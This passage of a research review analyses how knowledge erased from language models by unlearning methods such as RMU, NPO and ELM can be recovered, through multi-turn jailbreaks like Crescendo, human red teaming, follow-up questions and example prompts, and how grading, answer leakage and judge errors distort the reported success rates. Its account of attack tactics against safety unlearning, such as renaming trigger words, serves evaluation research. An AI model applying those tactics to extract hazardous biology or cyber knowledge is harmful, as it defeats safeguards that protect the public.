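These models may instead break down when the context is about biology. When biology examples came before harmless boundary questions, the RMU version of Zephyr-7B's score on those questions fell from 47 per cent to 25 or 26 per cent, while the original model's stayed at 99. Crescendo's gradual approach may have the same effect, because each turn adds more of the vocabulary that disrupts the model. Unlike the scripted program, the red teamers could notice when this happened and start again with other words.

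The answer format may matter too, since the people did not have to put the original technical question and its options to the model. Format can change how unlearning methods compare. On Qwen2.5-14B, a larger open model, *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports WMDP scores of 0.36 for NPO and 0.32 for RMU on multiple-choice questions, but 0.28 for NPO and 0.34 for RMU on open questions. Lower scores mean more thorough unlearning, so RMU did better on multiple-choice questions and NPO did better on open ones. NPO's low score on open questions may partly reflect that the model could not write coherent answers, because it also scored zero on school mathematics problems, where the RMU version scored 0.90.

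The best of Scale AI's automated attacks succeeded on only 11.6 per cent of the same questions with the same model, so asking free-response questions was not enough by itself to bring the knowledge back. The rest of the gap must come from the attackers, their budgets or the grading, and the evidence does not allow these to be separated.

The WMDP++ results are weak evidence of how much adapting to replies helps an attacker. On the biology questions, Crescendo and dialogue injection scored within one percentage point of each other on all five unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B, so Crescendo's few opportunities to change its script made no visible difference. On the cybersecurity questions, the largest gap for this model was on the OrthoGrad version, where dialogue injection's fixed dialogue scored 32.8 per cent and Crescendo scored 24.1. A better test of adaptation would use an attacker that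 reacts to errors and gibberish as well as to refusals. The team's conclusion that models are "relatively safe without full access" is therefore too broad. Their results support it only for two mostly scripted conversations with multiple-choice scoring, and people with just a chat interface have already extracted answers from an RMU model.

Scale AI's model is public, so researchers could resolve more of this conflict with modest resources. They could start by running the five-turn Crescendo script on it with multiple-choice scoring. A high score would suggest that the difference between the two RMU models explains much of the conflict. If the script failed, the cause would more likely be the attack or the answer format, because human attackers had already succeeded against this model. Researchers could then change one of these at a time, first by ending the same script with a free-response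 question, and then by replacing the script with an attacker model that responds to each reply.

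## Recovery through ordinary follow-up questions and earlier dialogue

Unlearned knowledge can come back without any attack. Pan and Wang tested unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B on the WMDP questions. They either asked a question and followed up as an ordinary user might, or held a short conversation first. All the questions were multiple choice, and they took the most probable letter as the model's answer.

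They trained the GA and NPO versions themselves and used published RMU versions. Their RMU version of Llama is the one Scale AI released, from which red teamers had extracted graded answers to 51.2 per cent of their questions. The results therefore show how the same model answers multiple-choice questions when no one is attacking it.

Llama's MMLU score fell from 57.4 per cent to 24.8 with GA and 27.7 with NPO, and Zephyr's fell from 55.2 to 23.9 and 23.0. The RMU versions lost only one or two points. Under direct questioning, the GA and NPO versions did little or no better than chance on any subject, so a conversation that raised their biology scores may have restored a general ability to answer questions.

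### Three kinds of follow-up

In each test, the model chose a letter and the tester then sent one more message. In the "told wrong" procedure, the tester said the letter was wrong and asked for the right one. In the "option removed" procedure, the tester sent the same message but ignored the model's first choice when scoring, so the model could not repeat it. In the "reconsider" procedure, the tester asked the model to think again without revealing whether it had been right.

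For "told wrong" and "option removed", the tester used the answer key to find the questions the model had got wrong, retried only those, and still counted the rest as correct. "Reconsider" covered every question. The table gives the percentage of biology questions answered correctly. The "retries" column covers only the questions retried under "option removed".

| Model | First answer | Told wrong | Option removed | Retries, option removed | Reconsider |
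|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 66.9 | 83.0 | 83.1 | 48.9 | 65.5 |
| Llama, GA | 25.0 | 59.2 | 75.7 | 67.5 | 41.5 |
| Llama, NPO | 24.9 | 69.7 | 70.2 | 60.3 | 47.8 |
| Llama, RMU | 26.9 | 31.9 | 53.8 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| Zephyr, original | 62.8 | 81.5 | 81.9 | 51.4 | 55.3 |
| Zephyr, GA | 24.9 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 62.2 | 28.9 |
| Zephyr, NPO | 24.7 | 54.3 | 69.2 | 59.1 | 25.1 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 32.1 | 39.8 | 55.8 | 34.9 | 29.2 |

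### What a guesser would score

Guessing alone would produce high scores when an option is removed, so these scores are less alarming than they look. A model that guesses at random gets 25 per cent of the questions right at first. On the other 75 per cent, the tester removes one wrong option and leaves three, so the score expected from guessing on the retried questions alone is 33.3 per cent. Across all questions, it is 25% + 75% × 1/3 = 50%.

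Llama with RMU scored 53.8 per cent overall and 36.8 per cent on the retries, close to both floors. It retried roughly 930 questions, and luck would usually produce an excess somewhat smaller than 3.5 points over that many. A general habit of choosing the longest option could raise the score without any biological knowledge, since *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42 per cent of the biology questions.

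Zephyr with GA, by contrast, scored 71.6 per cent overall and 62.2 per cent on the retries, far more than guessing would produce. Llama with GA scored even higher on the retries, at 67.5 per cent.

The original models did worse than this on their own retries, at 48.9 per cent for Llama and 51.4 per cent for Zephyr. The original Zephyr retried only the 37 per cent of questions it had failed, which were harder for it. The GA version failed 75 per cent at first, including many that the original had answered correctly, so its higher retry rate doesn't mean that unlearning added knowledge.

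Ordinary models also tend to do poorly on questions they have already failed. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) told five models which of their answers to a four-option mathematics test were wrong. The models corrected between 16.8 and 41.3 per cent of these answers. Two scored well below the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing at random among the other three options, probably because they often repeated their first answer.

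A fairer comparison would give the original Zephyr the same questions that the GA version failed, with the same options removed. Its likely score is about 69 per cent, assuming that the GA version's first letters were unrelated to the questions and that the original's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. The original would get 62.8 per cent right anyway. In a third of the remaining cases, the removed option would be its own wrong choice, and its second choice would then be right 51.4 per cent of the time. The GA version's 62.2 per cent is much closer to 69 than to the floor, so it had apparently kept most of the original's knowledge.

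Someone seeking hazardous information has no answer key to show which answers to retry. Suppose this person called every first answer wrong and accepted only a different letter. They would lose all the answers that were right at first, and a guessing model would finish with 75% × 1/3 = 25% correct. By the same calculation, Llama with GA would finish at 50.7% and Llama with RMU at 26.9%. The GA version would therefore still give many correct answers to someone who could not recognise them.

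### Asking the model to reconsider

The "reconsider" results are easier to interpret because the follow-up message contains no information about the right answer, so random guessing would still score 25 per cent. On the biology questions, Llama with NPO rose from 24.9 to 47.8 per cent, closing more than half of the gap to the original model's 66.9. On the cybersecurity questions, it rose from 26.9 to 33.3 per cent, compared with the original's 40.7. Llama with RMU did not improve on the biology questions, scoring 26.9 per cent before the follow-up and 26.8 after.

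Asking a model to reconsider does not generally make it more accurate. It lowered the original Llama's score slightly and the original Zephyr's by 7.5 points. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) had found similar declines in models that had not undergone unlearning. On a test of common sense, GPT-3.5's score fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent after it reviewed its own answers once. When the experimenters used the correct answers to decide when it should stop revising, its score rose to 89.7 per cent. Using the answer key can therefore make a model appear to improve, which is another reason to trust "reconsider" more than the two procedures that use the key.

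The changed answers are further evidence of residual knowledge. Llama with NPO changed 26.0 per cent of its answers and its score rose by 22.9 points, so at least 88 per cent of the changes must have replaced a wrong answer with a right one. If the model had been guessing, only about a third of the wrong answers it changed would have become right.

One possible explanation is that the GA and NPO versions defaulted to one answer letter. Several of them scored between 24.7 and 25.0 per cent at first, which is consistent with choosing the same letter for almost every question. Their knowledge could still have determined the order of the other three letters, and a follow-up that made the default letter less probable would have revealed it. Pan and Wang do not report how often each model chose each letter. They also did not score the second most probable letter in the first round, which would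 have shown whether the knowledge was visible without a second turn.

If the favourite-letter explanation is right, these models had mostly unlearned how to answer multiple-choice questions, and a user could recover much of the knowledge that seemed lost with one polite request. An adversarial attacker's tactics would deserve credit only if they raised the model's score above the level reached after that request.

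### Rigidity or missing knowledge

RMU looks the most robust of the three methods, but Pan and Wang doubt that it removed more knowledge than the others. They suggest that the RMU versions had become rigid and reacted less to what the user wrote. When told that an answer was wrong, the original Llama chose a different letter 99.8 per cent of the time, while the RMU version did so only 17.6 per cent of the time.

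They also varied the learning rate for GA and NPO, assuming that a higher rate means stronger unlearning. As they raised it, accuracy after the follow-up fell, but the models also changed their answers less and less, until they hardly reacted to either "told wrong" or "reconsider". A low score after a follow-up may therefore come from a model ignoring the follow-up rather than from more thorough forgetting.

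Zephyr with NPO, for example, changed only 1.2 per cent of its answers when asked to reconsider, and its score barely moved. But when the letter it first chose was removed from the options, it got 59.1 per cent of the retries right, so its fixed choice of letter had hidden a large amount of knowledge.

The evidence for rigidity is weaker for RMU. Pan and Wang left it out of the learning-rate experiment because they used ready-made RMU versions. Removing an option should also have overcome a simple habit of repeating the same letter, as it did for Zephyr with NPO, but both RMU versions stayed near the floor. When Llama with RMU changed a wrong answer under "told wrong", the new answer was right about 39 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent for the GA version (calculated from the published scores and change rates). Zephyr with RMU was not rigid when asked to reconsider. It changed 37.8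 per cent of its answers, slightly more than the original model did, and its score fell.

The RMU versions' letter choices therefore contained little recoverable knowledge, whether or not the models were rigid. This does not show that the knowledge was gone, because Scale AI's red teamers got answers from the same Llama version by asking free-response questions. A model may be unable to use its knowledge to choose between letters under one procedure but still express some of it in words under another.

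### Five exchanges before the question

Earlier conversation can also affect the answer to a new question. Pan and Wang wrote a program to ask the model five questions and, after each reply, confirm a right answer or correct a wrong one. They then had it ask the test question and scored only that answer.

The five questions were either from WMDP or about sociology, which is unrelated to the unlearning. Each set came in two formats, multiple-choice and without the answer options. The four combinations separate the effect of the subject from that of the format. The table gives scores on the biology questions. The KL version of NPO includes a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs on harmless text.

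| Model | No history | Biology, multiple-choice | Biology, open | Sociology, multiple-choice | Sociology, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 67.3 | 73.9 | 73.1 | 69.0 | 70.5 |
| Llama, GA | 25.1 | 25.5 | 26.2 | 25.5 | 25.8 |
| Llama, NPO | 25.3 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 31.8 | 29.4 |
| Llama, RMU | 27.2 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 28.6 | 28.0 |
| Zephyr, original | 62.5 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| Zephyr, GA | 25.1 | 33.6 | 24.7 | 31.3 | 25.5 |
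| Zephyr, NPO with KL | 25.0 | 35.0 | 24.8 | 26.1 | 24.7 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 31.0 | 25.3 | 26.5 | 29.9 | 30.0 |

Recovery was much smaller than after a follow-up about the same question. The largest gain was 10 points, for Zephyr with NPO and the KL penalty. On Zephyr, format mattered most, since multiple-choice histories raised several scores and open ones had almost no effect. On Llama with NPO, all four histories raised the score by 4 to 7 points.

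Some of these gains may not be recovered knowledge. The biology histories contained correct answers to other WMDP questions, from which a model might learn what correct options in this test usually look like. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. After they trained a small model on multiple-choice questions about invented authors, its accuracy also rose on questions about other invented authors, whom it could not have known. In Pan and Wang's experiment, the biology histories raised even the original Llama's score by 6 or 7 points. But sociology questions helped Llama with NPO about as much as biology questions did, so biology facts in the history cannot be the main reason for its recovery.

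More likely, the conversation partly repaired the model's general abilities, which made some of its biology knowledge visible. After the multiple-choice sociology history, the MMLU score of Llama with NPO rose from 27.7 to 35.8 per cent, a larger gain than on the biology questions.

The MMLU scores also change how RMU's results should be interpreted. Both RMU versions did worse on biology after a history of five biology exchanges, which Pan and Wang describe as stronger forgetting. But the same history lowered Llama's MMLU score from 55.2 to 22.95 per cent and Zephyr's from 54.3 to about 25, leaving both models unable to answer questions on almost any subject. Llama's score was identical after both biology histories, multiple-choice and open, and after both cybersecurity histories, which suggests that it may have chosen the same letter every time.

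A chance score after a biology conversation is therefore almost useless as evidence of what these models know. The sociology histories are a better test because they left both models' general abilities intact. After these histories, Llama with RMU scored 28.6 and 28.0 per cent on biology, barely above its 27.2 per cent without a history. An unrelated conversation did not restore the knowledge, even though the model still worked normally on other subjects.

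This result also bears on the conflict between Scale AI's human experiment and the automated attacks. People had extracted answers from this same model, yet multiple-choice scoring after a conversation about biology gave 24.7 per cent, almost the same as Crescendo's 24.8 per cent on the more heavily damaged RMU version that Diamant and colleagues trained. The procedure itself can produce a chance score, so differences between the two RMU versions are not needed to explain why automated tests found nothing.

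### Examples with the answers already supplied

Pan and Wang also replaced the conversation with five questions and their correct answers. The format of these examples mattered even more. Llama with NPO rose from 25.3 to 35.2 per cent after multiple-choice biology examples, but only to 25.8 per cent after the same examples in open form. Sociology examples produced a similar pattern, with scores of 32.1 per cent in multiple-choice form and 26.9 per cent in open form. Showing the model how to answer with a letter apparently mattered more than the biology content.

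The apparent conflict with the WMDP++ finding that examples recover almost nothing except from ELM mostly disappears when the two studies' examples have a similar format. Diamant and colleagues' examples left out the options and gave the answer in words, so they most resemble Pan and Wang's open examples. Diamant and colleagues' NPO version of Llama scored 29.5 per cent without examples and between 24.7 and 26.5 per cent with them. Their RMU version of Llama scored 24.7 per cent after examples from WMDP, and so did Pan and Wang's.

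The models' general ability after unlearning may explain some of the remaining difference. The NPO version of Llama in WMDP++ still scored 49.0 per cent on MMLU, so it had less general ability to regain than Pan and Wang's. The studies also used different training settings and formatted the examples differently. Running both sets of examples on the same unlearned models would show how much of the difference comes from the format, but nobody has done this.

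Open biology questions raised Llama with NPO to 31.0 per cent when it answered them itself in a conversation and received feedback, but only to 25.8 per cent when they were given as examples with answers. The feedback may have helped, since a message about a possible mistake also had a strong effect in the follow-up tests. A conversation without feedback would test this.

Pan and Wang did not test ELM, the exception in WMDP++. Diamant and colleagues tested it on Zephyr and found that the examples furthest from the hazardous material helped most. The model scored 26.6 per cent without examples, 39.7 after other WMDP questions, 47.1 after harmless questions on neighbouring subjects and 55.8 after ordinary school and college biology. If the examples had been supplying the missing facts, the WMDP questions should have helped most. The model's score on the harmless neighbouring questions rose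 from 28 to 93 per cent after examples of the same kind, which means that much of ELM's damage to nearby knowledge was also suppression.

ELM may be more vulnerable to added text because it leaves the model coherent. Jang and colleagues found that the ELM version of Zephyr answered about 90 per cent of the biology questions with a valid letter, whereas the RMU version often failed to produce one. Unrelated filler text restored ELM's answers but had no comparable effect on RMU. ELM trains the model to continue hazardous text as a novice would, and preceding text may make a question different enough from the training conditions to weaken that behaviour. With RMU, the wording of the question can still disrupt the model's activations, whatever comes before it.

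## Deciding whether the answer came from the model

To calculate a success rate, a grader must decide whether the model answered each question correctly. The grader chooses which reply to judge (in a conversation, this may be the last or the best one), compares it with a reference answer, and decides whether a partial answer counts. If the rate is meant to measure residual knowledge, the grader must also check that the model didn't get the answer from the questioner, a check that most published experiments omit.

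In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the criterion for a successful attack from the judge that applies it, which may be a person, a simple program or a language model. They find that jailbreak studies seldom state the criterion. For unlearning, the criterion would be that the answer is correct and that the model knew it from training, but the usual judges check only whether the answer is correct.

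### Letters, human graders and language-model judges

| Format | What it may wrongly count as knowledge | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer letter | Lucky guesses, cues in the options, hints that rule options out | Knowledge that the model can put into words but cannot use to pick a letter |
| Free response, human grader | Vague answers that a generous grader completes, answers the questioner supplied | Correct answers in wording the grader does not recognise |
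| Free response, language-model judge | Fluent wrong answers, repeated text, answers the questioner supplied | Correct answers in disguised wording or spread over several replies |

For every attack, Diamant and colleagues had the model answer by choosing one of four lettered options, which makes the grading repeatable. But this format always produces a letter, even from a model that would otherwise have refused or written gibberish, so it turns refusals and gibberish into guesses. It also tests whether the model can recognise the correct answer, which is easier than recalling it.

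Free-response answers have to be read and graded, which Scale AI's team did by hand. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* gives no rubric for partial answers and doesn't report how many graders read each answer or how often they agreed. Readers therefore cannot tell how many of the roughly 22 successes were borderline. If graders wrongly accepted four borderline answers, the correct rate would be 41.9 per cent instead of 51.2.

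A language model can grade thousands of answers cheaply, and it does not need to know the subject if researchers give it the reference answer. In *Leak@k* (2025), the judge receives a WMDP question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and rates the reply on three levels. The top level is for replies that explicitly support or analyse the correct answer, and the middle level is for relevant knowledge that does not directly support it. A tester who counted the middle level as a success would be measuring general knowledge of the subject. Even the top level could include a reply that analyses the correct answer at length and then rejects it.

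The judge in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) has a narrower task, which is to answer yes or no to whether the reply contains the reference answer. The core principle in its instructions is to ask what the model actually contributed. That principle is right for unlearning, but the judge is given only the question, the reference answer and the reply. It would need the whole transcript to apply the principle to a long conversation, because the questioner may have given the answer away in an earlier turn.

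### Answer leakage

Answer leakage occurs when the attacker's messages supply the answer or a usable hint. Suppose an attacker is testing whether a model retains the year the lighthouse changed to electricity, 1931. If the attacker mentions "the new electric lamp of 1931" and then asks for the year, a correct reply doesn't show that the model retained it, because the model could have copied it from the message. A program can catch this by searching the attacker's messages for the answer. That search would miss a message saying that the lamp was due in 1930 but arrived a year late, though the model could still work out the date from it.

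Diamant and colleagues encountered both kinds of leakage when they tried to include PAIR in WMDP++. In PAIR, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, a judge model scores the reply, and the attacker model uses the score to revise the prompt. In WMDP++, the attacker model's text went before a multiple-choice question, and sometimes that text stated the answer. The team added a check to the judging so that the target earned no credit for repeating a fact it had just read.

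The attacker model's text also contained indirect clues that pushed the target towards the correct option without stating it. The team found no reliable way to remove these clues and dropped PAIR from the final evaluation. A filter for hints is hard to design because any relevant context makes some answers more likely than others, and nobody has defined how much help is too much. PAIR probably makes the problem worse because prompts that contain hints tend to score better, which favours keeping the hints when the attacker model revises.

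Crescendo and dialogue injection, which stayed in WMDP++, mostly avoid leaking answers to the model because their scripts aren't written for individual questions. A more adaptive attacker would test the model harder but could also leak answers.

How much a hint helps depends on the answer format. Naming one of four options takes two bits of information (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). A one-bit hint that rules out two wrong options therefore doubles a guesser's chance from 25 to 50 per cent. The same hint helps much less when the model has to produce the answer without a list of options. This may be why PAIR obtained only one success on Scale AI's 43 free-response questions, although nobody checked its prompts there for leakage. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers disclose an "injection budget", the amount of information a test makes available to the attacker. They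 developed the idea partly for tests that train the unlearned model further, but a tester could also record how much information an attacker's messages reveal.

Training-based tests face the same problem. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) retrains unlearned models on related text to see whether the knowledge returns, and states as a key assumption that this text gives no direct information about the test questions. Studies of conversational attacks rarely state an equivalent assumption.

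### When the attacker is a person

People can also leak answers to the model in their prompts, often without intending to. Two of the three red teamers who answered the survey about Scale AI's RMU model said that describing a concept and giving it another name had worked well, because the usual word made the model produce gibberish.

Whether a definition contains the answer depends on the question. Suppose the word "lens" makes a model break down, so a tester instead describes a ring of glass prisms that gathers the lamp's light into a beam. That description doesn't reveal when the keepers installed the lens, but a model asked what the lens does only has to reword it. Checking Scale AI's result for this problem would require comparing each definition with the question it helped to answer, and the team has not published such a comparison.

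The timing of follow-up questions can leak the answer. A tester who knows the answer may ask "are you sure?" after wrong replies and move on after right ones. Each challenge then rules out an answer, as it did in the follow-up experiments where the tester used the answer key. In free response there are many more possible wrong answers, so a single challenge reveals less, but a tester can send many challenges. The tester may also ask for more detail whenever a reply comes close, so the final answer may depend a good deal on which replies the tester chose to pursue.

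A tester who does not know the answer cannot steer in this way, but *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* does not specify whether Scale AI's red teamers could see the reference answers. Most of the red teamers lacked university-level training in biology, so they probably could not have supplied many answers from memory. But one who attacked a different defence in the same study, on requests unrelated to unlearning, described using a second language model to prepare material for the conversation. Anyone who did the same on the biology questions could have got an answer from a model that had not undergone unlearning.

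### Controls that separate the sources

Three controls would help to show where an answer came from.

**The attacker answers alone.** Each red teamer attempts the questions without the unlearned model but with any other resource the experiment allows, such as a search engine. If the red teamer gets a question right, a later success on it is weak evidence that the answer came from the model. For an automated attack, the tester puts the questions to the attacker model, which takes almost no effort. An attacker model that scores at chance can supply few of the answers itself. Attempting the questions first may teach human red teamers something, so it is safer to have a comparable group attempt them instead.

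The tester replays the attacker's messages to a model never trained on the topic and asks it the same question. If this model answers correctly, the messages were enough to produce the answer. The tester has to cut the unlearned model's replies from the transcript, or at least those from the first one containing the answer onward, because otherwise the second model could copy the answer. The replay is imperfect, since some messages will refer to deleted replies.

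The ideal second model would match the original in everything except the targeted knowledge. A model with weaker general abilities might fail to use a hint that the unlearned model could use, and the tester would wrongly conclude that there was no leakage. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that researchers should judge unlearning against a model retrained without the unlearned data, because a model's outputs can look right while recoverable traces remain inside it. The paper proposes comparing the models' internal representations, but a retrained model would also suit the transcript test. Retraining is usually too expensive, so most testers would have to use another model of similar size that does badly on the topic.

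The attackers never see the answer key. They submit one final answer per question, and someone else grades it. Without the one-answer limit, a red teamer could submit ten candidates and leave the grader to find the right one. Withholding the key also makes the test more like real misuse, since a person looking for hazardous information would not have one. These controls will lower the success rate when the model gives the right answer but the attacker fails to recognise it. A tester who wants to know what the model contains, rather than what a novice could get from it, should therefore also grade the whole transcript and report both rates.

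Suppose red teamers succeed against an unlearned model on 20 of 40 free-response questions, a raw rate of 50 per cent. Given the same messages, a model never trained on the topic answers 6 of those 20. The unlearned model probably contributed something to the other 14 answers, or 35 per cent of all questions, because the messages alone were not enough to produce them. The 6 are not evidence either way, because the unlearned model may have known those answers too. The result is therefore best reported as a range of 35 to 50 per cent.

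Neither Scale AI's team nor Diamant and colleagues reported using any of the three controls. Yan and colleagues replayed identical dialogues to several models, which resembles the transcript control, but all of their models had learned the subject at some point. Pan and Wang came closest to using a blind attacker, because their "reconsider" message was the same whether the model had been right or wrong.

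Another way to rule out leakage is to use text that cannot contain the answers. Pan and Wang used conversations about sociology, and Jang and colleagues used unrelated filler against ELM. Because the filler contained nothing about biology, the recovery it produced is better evidence of residual knowledge than a similar score from an adaptive attack would be. The single passage in the enhanced GCG attack comes close to this standard, although Diamant and colleagues optimised it on some of the test questions.

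Outsiders cannot apply the transcript control to Scale AI's original result because the team withheld many of the biosecurity conversations. The team could still apply it to the conversations it kept.

### How often judges are wrong

Scale AI's team measured one judge, GPT-4o, against people. The comparison used HarmBench, where the judge decides whether a reply is harmful, rather than the biology questions.

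For the automated attacks, people reviewed all 464 responses that GPT-4o had labeled harmful and a random 100 that it had labeled harmless. They found no harmful responses among the 100. However, GPT-4o's precision, the share of flagged responses that were harmful, was low because it often flagged partial answers, harmful text unrelated to the request, and replies that merely repeated text from the prompt. Close equivalents of all three errors can occur in an unlearning test, and the last is the most direct form of answer leakage.

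Finding no harmful responses among 100 that GPT-4o had called harmless is only weak evidence that it missed few. Six attacks on three defences with 240 requests would produce 4,320 responses, so GPT-4o had called about 3,856 harmless. The sample is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3 per cent among these, which would mean more than 100 missed responses. GPT-4o could then have missed a fifth or more of the harmful responses.

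The published success rates for the automated attacks on these defences imply a total of exactly 464 successes, although the team say they counted a response only if a person agreed with GPT-4o. If people had rejected some of the 464, the total should be lower. Perhaps the published rates predate the human review, in which case the automated attacks did worse on HarmBench than the paper suggests.

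GPT-4o accepted between 88.4 and 94.3 per cent of the human red teamers' jailbreaks that reviewers had approved, depending on the defence. The paper calls this "precision", but it is sensitivity, the share of true successes that a judge accepts. GPT-4o thus appeared to miss some of the successful jailbreaks by people but none of those by automated attacks.

Long conversations create more chances for false positives. The team flagged a conversation if GPT-4o graded any reply in it as harmful. If a judge wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless replies and its errors were independent, it would flag about 40 per cent of harmless ten-reply conversations. The team kept such errors from inflating the success rate by using GPT-4o only to discard successes that people had already approved.

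*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a larger and more pessimistic audit, compares four automated judges with 6,642 human labels, covering five attacks on four models. It reports that the judges performed only slightly better than chance on average. People rated 1,437 of the responses as harmful, about 22 per cent (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). But another automated judge had already flagged every response in the set, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right. That made the task much harder than ordinary grading, so the near-chance result describes performance on doubtful cases.

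Two of the audit's findings still matter for unlearning. First, attacks that sample many responses collect false positives. In one comparison, the attack with the highest apparent success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's precision. Second, the judges agreed almost unanimously on some requests and were wrong, so a panel of language models is a poor substitute for checking a sample by hand.

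The human labels in the audit recorded whether the model complied, so a reply could count as harmful even if its technical content was false. Even a judge that matched these labels perfectly would be wrong for testing unlearning, where a false answer should count as a failed attack. The audit also did not test defences that make models write gibberish, as RMU does, and suggests that such defences might make judges even less reliable.

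### Correcting the rate

If a tester knows how often the judge errs, a formula can correct the success rate. Sensitivity is the share of true successes that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of true failures that it rejects. The judge's observed rate combines the successes it caught with the failures it let through:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

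Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this estimator to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and epidemiologists have long used it to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it for language-model judges and estimating both error rates on a calibration set, which is a sample of answers that people have also graded.

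If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, an observed success rate of 20 per cent is corrected to (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.85, or 17.6 per cent. An observed 5 per cent is corrected to 0, because this judge would report 5 per cent for a model that never gave a right answer. For this judge, the correction lowers observed rates that are under 33.3 per cent and raises those that are over it, because at high rates the judge misses more successes than it wrongly counts.

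*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the observed rate by the judge's precision. In the 20 per cent example, the precision is 79.4 per cent, which gives a corrected rate of 15.9 per cent. This is lower than 17.6 per cent because multiplying by precision removes false positives but does not restore the successes the judge missed. Precision changes with the true success rate, so a figure measured on the original model cannot be applied to the unlearned one without adjustment.

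An observed rate below 1 − specificity produces a negative estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the formula to reviews of scientific papers, sets such estimates to zero. That zero can give false confidence about unlearning. The paper estimates its judge's specificity at 0.968 from 91 correct decisions out of 94, but a sample of that size is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.91 to 0.99. With a specificity of 0.91, an observed rate of 5 per cent could consist entirely of false alarms, while with 0.99 most of it would be real.

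The correction also becomes unstable as the judge gets worse, because its denominator, usually called J, multiplies any error in the observed rate by 1/J. The judge in the example has a J of 0.85, so the effect is small. A judge that is right 57 per cent of the time on equal numbers of successes and failures has a J of 0.14, so an error of one percentage point becomes an error of about seven.

The judge may also make different errors on the original model than on the unlearned one, which makes the two hard to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50 per cent and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on both, but the observed rates are 46 and 60 per cent because the judge misses more successes on one system and raises more false alarms on the other. They recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each target and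 each attack.

Using one calibration for both systems can increase the error. In the example, the judge's sensitivity and specificity work out to 0.76 and 0.84 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.70 on the second. If a tester calibrated the judge on the first system and applied that correction to the second, the second system's observed 60 per cent would become 73 per cent, which is further from the true 50. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) analyses this problem in general and finds that the bias can become severe when J is small. A tester should therefore grade a sample from each model by hand, especially when one writes normal prose and the other often writes gibberish.

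None of this removes answer leakage. If the attacker gave the answer away and the model repeated it, the judge is right to mark it correct, so the formula has no error to correct. A tester could account for leakage by having graders read the full transcripts in the calibration set and count a success only when the model itself supplied the answer. Leaked answers that the judge marked correct would then count as false positives, which would lower its measured specificity, and the formula would correct for them.

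## The scores a result must be compared with

Even without grading errors or answer leakage, a success rate means very little by itself. Under Crescendo, the ELM version of Zephyr-7B answered 54.1 per cent of the biology questions correctly. That would be alarming if the original model scored 55 per cent and a model with no knowledge of the subject scored 25, but much less so if those scores were 95 and 50. To interpret the rate, a tester needs four other scores, measured on the same questions with the same answer format and grading.

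| Reference score | Why the tester needs it | Zephyr-7B with ELM, biology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Floor: a model with none of the targeted knowledge, under the same procedure | To separate knowledge from guessing | 25%, if the model guesses at random |
| Unlearned model, asked directly | To see what the attack added | 26.6% |
| Original model, asked directly | To see how much knowledge there was to lose | 65.9% |
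| Original model, under the same attack | To see what the attack does to a model that still has the knowledge | Not reported |

### How much of the lost score comes back

The second and third scores are enough to calculate the recovered share, which is the part of the fall in score that an attack reverses:

recovered share = (attacked − unlearned) / (original − unlearned)

Here "attacked" is the unlearned model's score under attack, and the other two are scores under direct questioning. For Zephyr with ELM under Crescendo, the recovered share is (54.1 − 26.6) / (65.9 − 26.6) = 27.5 / 39.3, or about 70 per cent. On the same model, dialogue injection recovered 49 per cent and the enhanced GCG attack 58 per cent. The highest share on the biology questions was 84 per cent, for enhanced GCG on the OrthoGrad version of Llama-3-8B. (These shares are calculated from the scores that Diamant and colleagues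 published.)

The recovered share is negative when an attack makes the model worse at answering. The SimNPO version of Zephyr scored 45.6 per cent when asked directly and 33.5 per cent under Crescendo, so its recovered share is (33.5 − 45.6) / (65.9 − 45.6), or about −60 per cent. The five-turn conversation interfered with the model's answers but did not remove any of its knowledge, and someone who wanted the information would have done better to ask directly.

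The recovered share is unstable when unlearning lowers the score only slightly. On the cybersecurity questions, ELM lowered Zephyr's score by only 12.4 points, so a gain of 1.7 points under Crescendo is a recovered share of 14 per cent. Testers should always report the scores beside the share.

The recovered share also ignores whatever the unlearning failed to hide in the first place. Zephyr with SimNPO kept about half of the original's margin over random guessing, (45.6 − 25) / (65.9 − 25), before anyone attacked it. A tester who wants to know how much of the original's knowledge an attacker can reach therefore needs a second measure, the surviving share:

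surviving share = (attacked unlearned model − floor) / (attacked original model − floor)

Researchers who attack unlearned models by training them further have used similar ratios. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) divides the unlearned model's accuracy after such an attack by the original model's accuracy after the same attack, which is the fourth reference score. It does not subtract the floor. If the original model scored 65.9 per cent after the attack, an unlearned model that scored 25 per cent by guessing would still have a "recovery rate" of 38 per cent.

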